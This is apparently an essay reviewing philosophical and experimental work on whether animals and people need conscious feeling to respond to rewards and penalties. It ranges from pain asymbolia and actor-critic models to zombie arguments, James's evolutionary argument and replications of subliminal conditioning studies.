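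Biologists describe motivation in animals without assuming distress. *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* distinguishes nociception, the detection and evaluation of tissue damage, from pain, which it treats as an aversive emotional experience. It places nociceptive sensitization between the two, as a change that motivates an animal to avoid or limit further damage. The review treats pain as having developed later from such mechanisms. If so, animals were motivated to avoid harm before they felt pain, although pain may have changed how that motivation worked.

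The most informative patient would still treat injuries as bad without finding them unpleasant, and some lobotomy patients partly fit this description. Gerrans reports that people who had the operation for chronic pain said their pain was as intense as before but no longer troubled them. Their automatic reactions to painful stimuli were intact and often exaggerated, so aversive behaviour does not always need distress. These reactions were reflexes, however, so a patient who learned new ways to avoid a pain she did not mind would be much stronger evidence against the need for feeling.

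The opposite problem occurs in people born insensitive to pain. Pictures of injuries can distress them, yet they suffer burns and cuts without noticing. One woman often realized she was being burned only when she smelled her own flesh. These people can feel distress, but it does not protect them when they get no information about an injury. Their cases therefore cannot show what unpleasantness adds when a person does get that information.

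Researchers also disagree about what people with asymbolia lose. Gerrans discusses the philosopher Colin Klein's proposal that patients feel the pain as if it were happening to somebody else. On that reading, they may have lost the sense that the threatened body is their own, which fits their indifference to threats fairly well. It also makes the cases less useful for isolating the effect of an unpleasant feeling, because patients may have lost both the feeling and the sense of ownership.

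The evidence about the brain is weaker still. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, tested a man called Roger. A viral infection at 28 had destroyed 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala, the regions that many researchers had linked to the suffering in pain. At 55 he put his hand in circulating water at 0 °C on four separate days. He rated his pain at the maximum of 10 on three of them and at 8.7 on the other. He also pulled his hand out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. (The men were much younger, with an average age of 29, and Roger's brain had had decades to adapt.)

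Feinstein and colleagues add that most of the early cingulotomy studies had poor controls. The only two that measured responses to painful heat or cold after the operation found that ratings of intensity and unpleasantness went up. They also knew of no study that had replicated asymbolia after damage to the insula. These problems don't refute what doctors saw at the bedside, but they make it unsafe to say that the operations remove only the unpleasantness of pain. Roger's case doesn't separate feeling from evaluation either, because he kept both his suffering and his tendency to withdraw.

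### Pain as the price of a bid

In *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman find that information alone could serve each of the functions they consider for pain. A reflex pulls the hand off a hot stove, and a stored negative value can keep it away next time. Someone who falls ill after a large dinner has to work out which dish to blame, and this "credit assignment" is a calculation. A programmer can motivate a self-driving car to avoid danger by giving danger a negative value in its reward function. The programmer could also strengthen that motivation, as feelings might, by changing the penalty from −10 to −100.

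They therefore look for a function separate from all of these. Their proposal starts from the actor-critic design in reinforcement learning, in which "actors" select actions and a "critic" evaluates the results. Their version has many actors, each a brain process that promotes its own plan. When someone is holding a very hot pot, one actor promotes dropping it and another promotes carrying it back to the stove. The actors bid for control, and the winner gains or loses credit depending on how things turn out.

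The person does best if control goes to an actor whose confidence is justified. But an actor can gain by being chosen, so the system needs protection against exaggerated bids. Kolodny and colleagues borrow a solution from the biology of honest signalling. Chicks in a nest call for food, but calling uses energy, so a chick that is barely hungry has less to gain from it. They suggest that all actors must likewise give up the same amount up front, from an account that reflects how much confidence they have earned. In their view, pain is this loss, and pleasant feelings refill the account.

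Suppose, for example, that a bid costs 3, a plan that works earns 5, and there are no fines. An actor whose plan works three times in four gains 0.75 × 5 − 3 = 0.75 per bid on average, so its account grows. An actor whose plan works only one time in four loses 1.75 per bid on average, so if it starts with 7, it will on average have nothing left after four bids. If bids were free, both actors would gain by bidding every time, but when a bid costs 3, an actor gains on average only if its plan works more than 60% of the time.

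Kolodny and colleagues give the example of someone reaching for blackberries through thorns. The scratches hurt, but the actor that promotes reaching still has enough bidding strength to prevail, so she carries on. Afterwards the system compares the sweetness of the berries with her original confidence and the damage to her arm, and the result makes her more or less likely to persist next time. The account explains rather well why people can override pain for a purpose but cannot switch it off. It also predicts that circuits running from the cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back carry a record of each actor's bidding strength, separate from any record of reward. Pain should deplete that strength and pleasure should restore it.

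Such a record would be evidence that the brain holds these auctions, but it would not show why anyone has to feel what is given up when a number could serve the same purpose.

Kolodny and colleagues raise this problem themselves and answer that, according to several theories, feeling cannot be separated from function. The theory they favour identifies experience with certain structural properties of how a system's states change over time. If that is right, any system that undergoes the penalty in the right way is in pain, and nothing further needs explaining. But someone who thinks pain exists to motivate could likewise say that a motivating signal, processed in the right way, is the feeling. The objection that motivation is merely informational would then fail as well.

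They also ask why pain should work better than wiring the critic directly to suppress the actor at fault, and reply, "It isn't necessarily." Early animals may have regulated their behaviour without felt pain, and once it had evolved, their descendants may not have been able to lose it easily. This hypothesis is reasonable, and it implies that animals could have learned from penalties before any of them felt one, which the necessity claim rules out.

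### A planner with nowhere to stop

Another argument that a reward must be felt starts from planning. A shopper wants eggs so that she can make dinner, and wants dinner so that she will stop being hungry. If every goal were worth pursuing only for the sake of another goal, she would have no reason to begin. According to this argument, something must therefore be valuable in itself, and it has to be a feeling.

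We can test this with the model-based formula because it needs a starting value for at least one outcome. Suppose that being fed has a fixed value of 10, cooking leads to being fed with probability 0.9, and a trip to the shop leads to cooking with probability 0.8. Cooking is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the trip is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. Staying on the sofa is worth 0, so the planner goes to the shop. Without the 10, the planner has no basis for ranking the shop above the sofa, so it stalls. The argument is right that a planner needs a stopping point, but a fixed number is enough to provide one.

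The conclusion seems to follow because "intrinsic" has two meanings. It can mean that the planner does not derive the value from any other value, or that the thing valued is good for somebody for its own sake. The 10 is intrinsic only in the first sense, which is all the planner needs to start planning.

A planner can have several ultimate goals and choose between them without a higher one. A defender could object that evolution had no way to give animals one fixed aim, since they cannot observe their own fitness. They have many drives instead, such as hunger, thirst and fear, which often conflict, and settling a conflict seems to require a higher aim, which would restart the regress. But a planner can assign 10 to being fed and 6 to being rested, then pick whichever plan has the highest total. It needs no further goal as a reason for doing this, because that is how it works. The numbers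 can also change with the body, so that being fed is worth 10 before dinner and 1 after it. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry describe models of roughly this kind, which calculate a reward's value from the distance between the agent's present state and the state it would be in with the reward.

Someone who decides that her hunger is unimportant is still hungry. A planner's reward of 10 would persist in the same way if the planner's reasoning could not change it. Otherwise, a planner that could reflect might ask why it should care about the 10, and then stop caring.

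Pain still seems to justify an action better than a stored value does. "Because it hurts" sounds like a good reason to let go of a hot pot, whereas "because the stored value is −10" only describes what will happen. Moncoucy and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's question about how organisms went from doing things for reasons to having reasons. Feelings may well be the answer, and an agent without them might have no reasons of its own. But an agent can change its behaviour because of a penalty without having a good reason to, so this point is about what it means to care about an incentive rather than what an agent needs in order to respond to one.

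People with akinetic mutism, who are awake but hardly move or speak, somewhat resemble the stalled planner. Feinstein and colleagues mention reports from the early 1950s of patients who had both this condition and a marked indifference to pain after large lesions on both sides of the brain that affected the anterior cingulate cortex. A lesion that removed the planner's 10 would make the planner just as inactive whether or not the 10 had ever been a feeling, so these cases don't show that the patients did nothing because nothing felt good or bad to them.

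## Could a creature without experience respond in the same way?

Philosophers imagine a more extreme case than the planner, whose 10 was not a feeling. A zombie feels nothing but matches a person in every physical detail, so by definition it responds to every incentive as the person does. The driver's zombie twin pays for parking while the chance of a fine is 10%, and stops paying when the council announces that the chance has fallen to 5%. It also pulls its hand out of a fire, complains about the burn and keeps away from fires afterwards.

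### What zombies can show

If this description is coherent, it refutes the claim that consciousness is logically necessary for responding to incentives. The spreadsheet in the car was already a possible counterexample, but a defender of the claim could say that it responds only in a thin sense. The defender can't say that about the zombie, because it does everything a person does.

However, the argument doesn't apply to the weaker claims, because being able to describe a zombie is no evidence that the laws of nature allow one or that any animal was ever like one.

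Fitch and colleagues doubt that zombies are possible even in principle. They argue that natural selection acts on inner states only through their effects on behaviour, so experience can have evolved for a purpose only if it changed what animals did. If experience did something that nothing else could do, a creature without it would behave differently. They admit that a believer in zombies could accuse them of assuming the answer, and the accusation is partly fair. If only experience can do a particular job in real animals, zombies are impossible in our world, but a philosopher could still describe a world with other laws in which something else did that job.

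Moncoucy and colleagues instead set zombies aside as a merely logical possibility, because their theory is about abilities that animals actually evolved. This is a good answer to the zombie argument, because the possibility of zombies doesn't refute such a theory, just as aircraft don't refute an account of how birds fly.

But the reply assumes that feeling had a useful function in our own history, and feeling would have been present in that history even if it were a useless by-product. Moncoucy and colleagues also think that the steps towards consciousness probably happened several times, in slightly different forms, on different branches of the evolutionary tree. If so, flexible learning from rewards may have evolved without feeling on one of those branches, in our own world rather than an imagined one.

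Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, thinks that animals without experience exist, and he models their perception on blindsight. His main example is Helen, a rhesus monkey whose primary visual cortex another researcher had removed. She seemed completely blind until Humphrey began offering her treats. Within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple, unlike Marcel's thirsty patient, who would not reach for the glass. Seven years later she could run around a cluttered arena and pick up peanuts from the floor.

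Humphrey believes that Helen had no visual sensations, partly because she lost confidence and stumbled when upset, and partly because human patients with similar damage report seeing nothing. Even if he is right, she could presumably still taste the apple. Her behavior is evidence that an animal can find a reward without visual experience, but not that a reward can influence an animal that feels nothing.

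### What a desire gains by being conscious

Rosenthal reaches a sceptical conclusion without appealing to zombies. He asks what would change if one of an ordinary person's thoughts or desires were not conscious. The driver wants to keep her money and believes that a fine is likely. According to Rosenthal, this desire and belief lead her to pay for parking because of their content, or what they are about. Thoughts and desires have content whether or not they are conscious, so they should lead to the same action either way.

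Rosenthal finds support in experiments by Benjamin Libet and later by Patrick Haggard on simple movements, such as moving a finger. In these experiments, brain activity came before the conscious decision to move. Rosenthal suggests that this early activity was itself the decision, which caused the movement and became conscious only afterwards. He suspects that each thought in a chain of reasoning also has its effect before it becomes conscious, though he grants that this would be harder to test. But moving a finger for no particular reason is not much like responding to a fine, so these experiments give only limited support to his view of incentives.

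Some tasks, such as adding up a column of figures, go better when people think about them consciously. Rosenthal argues that people learn arithmetic in words, and that putting each step into words makes them more efficient and makes the step conscious. If he is right, consciousness accompanies the improvement but doesn't cause it.

He still has to explain why so many desires are conscious. On his theory, a desire is conscious when the person has a further thought that she has that desire, provided that she didn't consciously work this out from evidence. He imagines talking creatures who explain their own and others' behaviour by attributing it to thoughts and desires. With practice they begin to attribute desires to themselves without noticing any evidence, and those desires become conscious. Explaining behaviour helps them live together, but this last step adds no important benefit. Conscious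 desire would then be a by-product of language and social life, and a dog could want a biscuit, and sit to get it, without consciously wanting anything.

This weakens Aumann's step from wanting to conscious emotion. But Rosenthal's argument covers only thoughts, desires and intentions, not sensations, so it applies better to the townspeople who don't want to pay 500 for littering than to someone who has burned her hand. His dog may well have conscious perceptions, in which case it is not a zombie. Rosenthal also thinks that the consciousness of a desire has some effects, so he is not an epiphenomenalist, but he considers them too small and varied for natural selection to have favoured that consciousness.

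### James's argument from pleasure and pain

Pleasure and pain are harder to dismiss. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), argued that if they had no effects, their match with what helps and harms us would be a coincidence. The philosopher William Robinson (2014), in *James’s Evolutionary Argument*, sets out the reasoning in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. For the most part, things that are good for us are pleasant and things that are bad for us are unpleasant.
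2. If pleasantness and unpleasantness had no effect on behaviour, nothing would explain this match.
3. If they do affect behaviour, natural selection can explain it.
4. So the view that they affect behaviour is the better one.

Suppose one of our ancestors found burns painful and another found them delightful. If feelings affect behavior, the second would have stayed in the fire and left few descendants. If feelings do nothing, as epiphenomenalists hold, both would have pulled back equally fast, and selection would not have favored either. James thought epiphenomenalists would therefore have to believe in an "a priori rational harmony" between feelings and survival, which he considered unscientific. He knew the match is imperfect, since people enjoy getting drunk, but held that such exceptions involve experiences that are not vital or not universal.

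According to Alexander Klein's *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism* (2019), James had grounds for crediting selection, rather than learning, with people's enjoyment of what does them good, because the pleasures and pains most essential to life follow patterns that are inborn, shared by all humans, and systematically dependent on particular brain states.

Epiphenomenalists can reply that selection worked on the brain states. A burn causes a brain state that makes the animal withdraw and also produces pain. Animals with this wiring survived, so evolution explains why pain accompanies burns even though the pain itself has no effect.

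An obvious objection is that this still doesn't explain why the brain state that causes withdrawal produces pain rather than pleasure. Natural selection can't explain it if experience has no effects, as epiphenomenalists believe, because an animal that had the same brain states but enjoyed being burned would have had just as many offspring.

Moving the coincidence does make it smaller, though. Suppose ten activities help a creature survive, and each independently has an even chance of feeling pleasant or unpleasant. The chance that all ten feel pleasant is 1 in 1,024. But if one kind of brain state drives approach in all ten cases, and one law of nature fixes how that kind of state feels, then the activities all feel pleasant or all feel unpleasant, and the chance is 1 in 2. Nobody knows how to assign real odds to a law of nature, so these numbers only illustrate the point. The reply is therefore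 much stronger if the brain has a common signal for good things than if it handles food, warmth and sex separately.

Epiphenomenalists can also argue that the same difficulty faces interactionists, who believe that feelings are not physical but do affect the brain. Robinson agrees with Joseph Corabi's *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument* (2014) that selection cannot explain why pain leads to avoidance. If pain attracted animals and pleasure repelled them, selection would have favoured animals that found burns pleasant, because they would have fled from the pleasure. So interactionists also depend on a law that pain repels and pleasure attracts, and they cannot explain why it isn't the reverse.

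Physicalists believe that a feeling is a brain event. Robinson points out that, as far as anyone could have known in advance, the event that turned out to be pleasure might have turned out to be pain, with every neuron behaving as it does now. Physicalism would then explain the match no better than epiphenomenalism does. A physicalist could answer that an identity needs no further explanation, just as nobody asks why there is water wherever there is H₂O. Gutfreund also mentions identity as one way out of the puzzle of how feelings can cause what neural circuits already cause. But identity also rules out zombies, since a creature with the same brain events would have the same feelings.

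Corabi had once defended James against Robinson, but by 2014 he believed that he could refute every argument of this kind. According to Robinson, Corabi wants the evidence in its most exact form, such as that a particular type of cut produces a particular feeling and a particular movement. Physicalism alone doesn't predict any such combination, because it doesn't say which brain event is which feeling. Robinson accepts this but thinks it misses James's point. What needs explaining is the broad match between benefit and pleasure, and selection would not be expected to settle the details. Once a burn hurts enough to make the animal withdraw, there is little pressure to adjust the pain any further. I find Robinson's

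 reading the more natural one, since James was asking about the general pattern.

A better answer for James's defenders is that the reversed world makes no sense. They can say that part of being unpleasant is making us want the experience to stop, so no law of nature could make agony attractive. *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?* (Wright, 2024) defends James against Robinson and others, and discusses Hedda Hassel Mørch's related proposal that pleasure and pain have "phenomenal powers", meaning roughly that they make us act because of how they feel. Epiphenomenalists cannot accept this proposal, because they hold that pain never makes anyone act.

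The argument therefore depends largely on whether pain that attracts is impossible or merely hard to imagine. People may find it hard to imagine only because pain and the urge to escape have nearly always come together in their experience. As Robinson says, the argument is still formidable, because epiphenomenalists must either explain the match or give a reason to think that nobody else can. But even if James is right, his argument shows only that pleasure and pain cause behavior in creatures that have them. A creature without them might respond to the same rewards and penalties by other means.

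### One trait or two?

Mikhalevich warns that selection might also have favoured valence and produced experience only as a by-product. She argues that many theorists show that valence is useful and then conclude that consciousness is useful too, but that this follows only if valence and experience belong to the same trait.

Whether a creature could respond to incentives without experience depends partly on what valence is. Mikhalevich uses two accounts of valence from the philosopher Peter Carruthers. On the hedonic account, valence is a felt quality, so every state with valence is conscious. On the other, valence represents how good or bad something is, and this representation need not be conscious. Some slugs and snails have a nerve circuit that labels incoming signals as rewarding or aversive and then drives approach or avoidance. These animals feel something if the circuit has valence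 in the hedonic sense, but if it only represents value, they may respond without feeling anything.

Mikhalevich shows that the hedonic account doesn't make experience an adaptation by definition, though it may seem to. Suppose that a quirk of development made every bird's feathers blue. Birds would fly just as well with feathers of another colour, so selection for flight would not have been selection for blueness. Similarly, every state with valence could be conscious without the consciousness contributing anything to what valence does. To show that it does contribute, one would have to show that valence would work less well if it were not felt, which is the zombie question again, applied to real animals.

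If valence and experience are separate but causally connected, valence might cause experience as a side effect, or the two might have evolved to work together in making decisions. Experience might also have begun as a by-product and become useful later, as feathers may have kept animals warm before they helped them fly. Moncoucy and colleagues describe something similar when they compare the way feelings became goals to a runaway process.

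Humphrey assumes that anything as surprising as experience can hardly be a by-product. Mikhalevich, more cautiously, agrees that a complex and resource-intensive trait is probably useful, but says nobody has yet shown independently that consciousness has either property. It may seem complex mainly because we value it. But a biologist who called consciousness a by-product would still have to explain what selection favoured and how development tied experience to that trait.

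### Consciousness as a way to find partners

Bidner and Francois accept much of epiphenomenalism but still give consciousness an evolutionary advantage. In their model, a brain state produces both an action and the accompanying experience, so the experience doesn't cause the action. The experience matters only for what people tell potential partners about themselves.

Each agent is either a cooperator or a cheat. Each also has a level of consciousness, where 0 means no experience and higher levels mean a greater variety of experiences. Agents produce in pairs, and what they produce depends only on who cooperates. Suppose that two cheats get 2 each, two cooperators get 6 each, and a cheat paired with a cooperator gets 12 while the cooperator gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because an agent always gets more by cheating, whatever its partner does, but both get more if they both cooperate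 than if they both cheat.

Agents pair at random with others who describe the same kind of inner life. Describing their own inner life doesn't lower their payoff, but faking a cooperator's lowers it by C. Both C and the biological burden of having experiences rise with the level of consciousness. Agents can fake only an inner life at their own level, an assumption Bidner and Francois consider harmless as long as faking a richer inner life is at least as burdensome as having one.

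Let p be the chance that someone who presents himself as a cooperator is one. A cheat gains an extra 12 − 2 = 10 from a cooperative partner, so he is better off faking when 10p is greater than C, the payoff he loses by faking. Suppose that C is 4 and only 20% of agents are cooperators. In equilibrium, 37.5% of the cheats fake, which is 30% of the population. Half of all agents then present themselves as cooperators, and 40% of those are genuine. A faker gains 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, which equals C, so no cheat has a reason to change. If more than 40% of agents are cooperators, every cheat fakes, and p is the share of cooperators.

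Over generations, whichever type does better becomes more common. When all the cheats fake, the two types do equally well if

1 + 5p = 2 + 10p − C

The left side is the average payoff for a cooperator, who gains an extra 6 − 1 = 5 from having a cooperative partner. The right side is the average payoff for a faking cheat. When C is 4, the two sides are equal at p = 0.6, so the population settles at 60% cooperators. If cooperators are more common than that, cheats do better and spread, and if they are rarer, cooperators do better. This balance requires a cooperative partner to be worth more to a cheat than to a cooperator. Otherwise, one type generally dies out, and consciousness cannot develop beyond the lowest level.

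Agents without experience have no inner life to describe, so cooperators among them cannot find each other. Cheats take over, and everyone gets a payoff of 2. The table shows the results at higher levels if the cost of faking starts at 4 and rises by 1 per level, while the biological cost starts at 1 and rises by 0.5 per level.

| Level of consciousness | Cost of faking | Cooperators in the long run | Average payoff | Biological cost | Net payoff |
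|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 60% | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 80% | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 100% | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 100% | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Consciousness evolves up to level 3 and stops there, because everyone already has a cooperative partner and further experiences would only reduce payoffs. With these payoffs, consciousness can go beyond level 1 only if faking at that level reduces the faker's payoff by between 3 and 6. A smaller reduction leaves too many fakers for the benefits of consciousness to outweigh its biological burden, while a larger one lets cooperators take over at level 1, so higher levels bring no further benefit.

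An agent at level 0 responds to the payoffs of production as well as any other, and does worse only because it cannot find good partners. The model makes consciousness useful, but not necessary for responding to incentives. But it also assumes that an agent without experience has nothing to report. A zombie, which behaves like a conscious person but feels nothing, would describe an inner life in great detail. Cooperators and cheats differ in the brain states behind their behaviour. A cooperator could describe how he reacts when he sees someone cheated, and a cheat would have to learn those reactions to imitate him, whether or not either of them felt anything. Bidner and Francois partly concede this, writing that no useful function seems to require experience. They ask instead what experience would have to be like if it had evolved to help cooperators meet. It would have to be private, for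 example, since nobody would need to describe an inner life that others could see.

The model also doesn't answer James's question of why burns hurt. Bidner and Francois imagine a cooperator who sees the color red whenever anyone is cheated, and a cheat who sees it only when he is the victim. How red looks to them makes no difference, as long as they see it on different occasions. By the same reasoning, partners could sort themselves just as well if burns felt delightful and sugar tasted vile.

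## Can rewards and threats work on people who are unaware of them?

Researchers can keep an ordinary person from noticing a particular reward, though they cannot recruit someone who behaves normally but has no consciousness at all. The usual method is masking, in which a picture appears very briefly between two meaningless patterns and people report seeing only the patterns.

The experiments differ in what people are unaware of. In some, people know how to earn money but not how much is on offer. In others, they must learn which symbol signals a win and which a loss without consciously seeing the symbols. In a few, the reward itself produces no feeling that people can report.

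### Working harder for unseen money

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Pessiglione and colleagues (2007), in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, had volunteers squeeze a handgrip for money, knowing that a harder squeeze would earn them more of the sum at stake. Before each squeeze, a picture of a pound coin or a penny flashed up. *Measuring anhedonia*, a review of measures of lost interest and pleasure, reports that people put in more effort for the larger sum even when they could not say how much was at stake.

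*What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of research on animal sentience, describes similar results. Hidden pictures of food had much the same effect on effort as hidden money. Zedelius and colleagues found that people memorised words better when a hidden picture promised a larger payment, and Capa and colleagues reported a similar gain on a task that relied on working memory.

In *The unconscious eye opener*, Bijleveld, Custers and Aarts (2009) measured people's pupils, which widen with mental effort. A hidden 50-cent coin widened them more than a hidden one-cent coin when people had to remember five digits, but not when they had to remember three. So the coin's value seems to have mattered only when the task called for extra effort. If hidden coins simply excited people, whatever their effort would earn, that wouldn't easily explain this result. Excitement is worth considering because,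 in an experiment described in *Measuring anhedonia*, people tried harder when a visible positive word was shown with hidden words such as "vigorous", which prepared them for forceful action.

In all the experiments with hidden money, people had heard the rules beforehand. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* points out that nobody knows whether the hidden rewards would have had the same effect if people had needed to learn the task from the rewards. A hidden pound changes the amount at stake in a task the person already understands, much as a driver who knows about parking fines might become more careful after passing a sign that shows a higher fine, without noticing that she read it.

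### Learning from symbols nobody saw

Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008), in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, tested whether people could learn a new incentive from symbols they could not see. Instrumental conditioning means learning to act in ways that bring rewards or avoid penalties. Twenty volunteers played three sessions, each with three unfamiliar symbols. On every trial, one symbol appeared behind a mask for 33 or 50 milliseconds, and the volunteer chose between a safe response, which paid nothing, and a risky one. The risky response won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another and paid nothing after the third. Volunteers saw the result but not the symbol, so the researchers told them to follow their intuition.

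Each session had 120 trials, or 40 per symbol. On average, people took the risk on about 24 of the 40 winning trials and 17 of the 40 losing ones. This earned them an average of £7.50, compared with nothing for guessing. By the end, 63% of their responses were correct. When the researchers later showed them the symbols unmasked, people preferred the winning ones, though nobody reported having seen them before. Brain scans fitted the model-free update. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards, followed both the stored value V and the gap r − V between what people got and what they expected.

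To check that the masks worked, the researchers flashed two masked symbols three seconds apart and asked volunteers whether they noticed any difference. The volunteers were right 48% of the time, and their average d′ was 0.08. This measure compares how often people say "different" when the symbols differ with how often they say it when the symbols are the same. It is 0 for someone who can't tell the symbols apart, and about 1 for someone who says "different" for 69% of differing pairs and 31% of identical pairs. The researchers dropped two more volunteers who could describe parts of the symbols. Those two had also won unusually large sums, which suggests that even a partial glimpse helps a lot.

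Later attempts to repeat this result have mostly failed. In *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023) carried out a registered replication, committing to a method before they collected the data. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry on *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, lists this attempt as a failure and quotes its finding of "evidence for absence of unconscious learning". *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* describes another failure, in which people's hearts slowed markedly after mistakes when they had seen the symbol. *Sensorimotor predictions shape reported conscious visual experience*, which used a different way of hiding pictures, also found strong evidence that people had not learned which action went with which hidden picture.

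In *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024) tried to make the learning easier. They used only two symbols, one to approach and one to avoid, and every response won or lost a token. After each trial, participants said whether the symbol was symmetrical and whether they had any confidence in their answer. Only one of the two symbols was symmetrical, so anyone who could see the symmetry could have used it to learn the task. The researchers removed every masked trial with a correct and confident answer and excluded anyone who had many such trials, which left 25 of the 38 participants.

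People learned quickly when the symbols were in plain view, reaching an average d′ of 2.90. When the symbols were masked, the average was 0.03 after 70 trials. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 0.06, so the results were about 17 times more likely if nobody had learned than if people had learned about as well as they do from barely visible symbols. This test could have missed a very small effect, but probably not one as large as that reported in the 2008 experiment.

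The tokens were visible, and people did respond to them. After failing to learn the masked symbols, they completed 70 more masked trials with the same two symbols. After a win, they repeated their response 60% of the time, although this could not help them because the next symbol might be the other one.

Some later results are positive. *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* (Mastropasqua and Turatto, 2015) reports two experiments in which people learned from hidden symbols if they were attending to the place where the symbols appeared, but not when something briefly drew their attention elsewhere. Wandering attention doesn't obviously explain the failures to find learning, however, since Skora and colleagues showed each symbol straight after a cross that people had to keep their eyes on.

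Skora and colleagues also tested symbols whose meaning people already knew. People completed 70 trials with two visible symbols, then continued with the same symbols masked. Their average d′ fell to −0.26, which is no better than guessing. This is hard to reconcile with the coin experiments, in which a hidden picture of something familiar did change behaviour, but the tasks differ. In the coin experiments, people only had to vary how hard they squeezed, whereas here they had to choose between two responses. People have also handled coins for most of their lives, but these participants had seen each symbol only about 35 times. Skora and colleagues think much longer practice could plausibly turn the response into a habit that no longer needs awareness.

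### Who counts as unaware?

Researchers measure awareness in two main ways. In an objective test, people choose between alternatives, such as whether a picture was "symmetrical" or "asymmetrical", and count as unaware if they do no better than chance. In a subjective test, they report what they saw or how sure they are. The results can conflict. Someone with blindsight may choose correctly while insisting that he sees nothing, so he counts as aware on the objective test but not on the subjective one. Neither test measures experience directly, because both depend on information that the person can use to answer. If Block is right that experience can occur without access, someone could fail both tests and still have experienced the picture.

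An objective test can also miss awareness because it is too short. In the 2008 experiment, a volunteer who got 70 of the 120 comparisons right, or 58%, would still have counted as performing at chance. The group's average of 48% makes it unlikely that many did so well. Pessiglione and colleagues also found that people's scores on this test had a correlation of 0.26 with their winnings, which was not significant, but with only 20 people the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6.

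Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, describes how large this problem can be. He and two colleagues pooled 67 experiments on a different kind of learning. None had found significant awareness on its own, but the pooled results showed that participants were slightly but clearly aware of what they had supposedly learned unconsciously.

Another error arises when researchers test everyone and afterwards keep only the trials or people that appear unaware. Suppose that a woman completes 200 trials. On 100 of them she sees the symbol and chooses correctly 90% of the time. On the other 100 she doesn't see it and can only guess, so she is right 50% of the time. She then reports whether she saw it, but 20% of her reports are wrong in each case. Her "unseen" trials will consist of 80 that she really didn't see and 20 that she did:

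80 × 0.50 + 20 × 0.90 = 58 correct choices out of 100

The participant appears to choose correctly 58% of the time without awareness, although she never used a symbol she had not seen. If half of her reports of whether she saw the symbol were wrong, the figure would be 70%, her average over all trials. Statisticians call this drift towards the overall average regression to the mean.

People can score zero on an awareness test and still have some awareness. Shanks simulated 200 participants who each had a single store of conscious knowledge, which determined both their performance and their score on an awareness test, with separate random error added to each. Performance averaged 101, where 0 meant no effect. Those who scored zero or less on the awareness test still averaged 64, because most of them had some awareness and random error had lowered their test scores without affecting their performance.

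The size of the error depends on the correlation between the measures of awareness and performance. With a correlation of 0.28, people who are 1.3 standard deviations below average in awareness should be only about 0.36 below average in performance. Shanks applies this to an experiment by Clark and Squire, in which a tone or a burst of noise warned people of a puff of air to the eye. People who seemed unaware of the connection learned to blink if the warning overlapped with the puff, but not if there was a gap between them. Awareness and blinking were almost uncorrelated when the two overlapped and strongly correlated when there was a gap, so selecting people who seemed unaware could have produced the difference by itself. This doesn't prove that the learning was conscious, since unconscious learning would also produce a low correlation.

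Researchers still disagree about whether to select trials by visibility. Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023) offer a possible solution in *Progressing, not regressing*. In a joint paper on best practice, 32 researchers allowed such selection, but Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* that the field should abandon it. A low visibility rating shows that the evidence was weak on one trial, not that the person was unable to tell the pictures apart under those conditions. In Schmidt and colleagues' data, people who gave the lowest rating could often still tell the pictures apart.

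Schmidt and colleagues prefer to look for conditions in which a picture's effect grows as its visibility falls. If a hidden coin increased effort more as it became harder to see, a few trials wrongly classed as unseen could not explain the effect. Researchers have found this pattern in simple reactions, such as responding faster to a target after a hidden picture that resembles it. Looking for the same pattern would test hidden rewards much better than searching again for trials on which nobody saw anything.

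Selecting trials after the fact tends to create false successes, so it doesn't explain the failures that Skora and colleagues found. But their strict rule may have removed some of the trials where the masked symbols had the most influence.

### Unseen threats

In fear conditioning, the standard way to study how people learn to expect something unpleasant, one picture or tone regularly comes before a mild shock or a loud noise, and another does not. Researchers compare reactions to the two, such as sweating or the strength of a startle. Mertens and Engelhard (2020), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning*, collected 41 studies in which researchers had hidden the connection or looked at people who had not noticed it. In 25 of these, the researchers concluded that people could learn the connection without awareness, at least under some conditions,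 and in the other 16 they concluded that people could not.

In the 30 studies with usable statistics, the average effect was about half a standard deviation (0.49), which psychologists would call medium. Mertens and Engelhard think this figure is misleading. Small studies with weak results seem to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowers the effect to 0.33. A real effect should also produce mostly very small p-values, but 11 of the 20 significant results fell between 0.025 and 0.05. Better studies were less likely to report learning without awareness. When a study had several measures, Mertens and Engelhard chose the one its authors considered most sensitive to unaware learning, so even their corrected average may be too high.

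The order of the trials was a problem in 38 of the 41 studies. Researchers rarely let the same kind of trial occur more than twice in a row, so after two safe trials a shock is certain. Someone who senses that a shock is due will sweat at the right moment without having learned anything about the picture.

The criterion for awareness also greatly affected how many people counted as unaware. In one study, eight out of ten people counted as unaware when awareness meant rating a shock as at least 75% likely after the warning picture and at most 25% likely after the safe one. When both thresholds were 50%, only four did.

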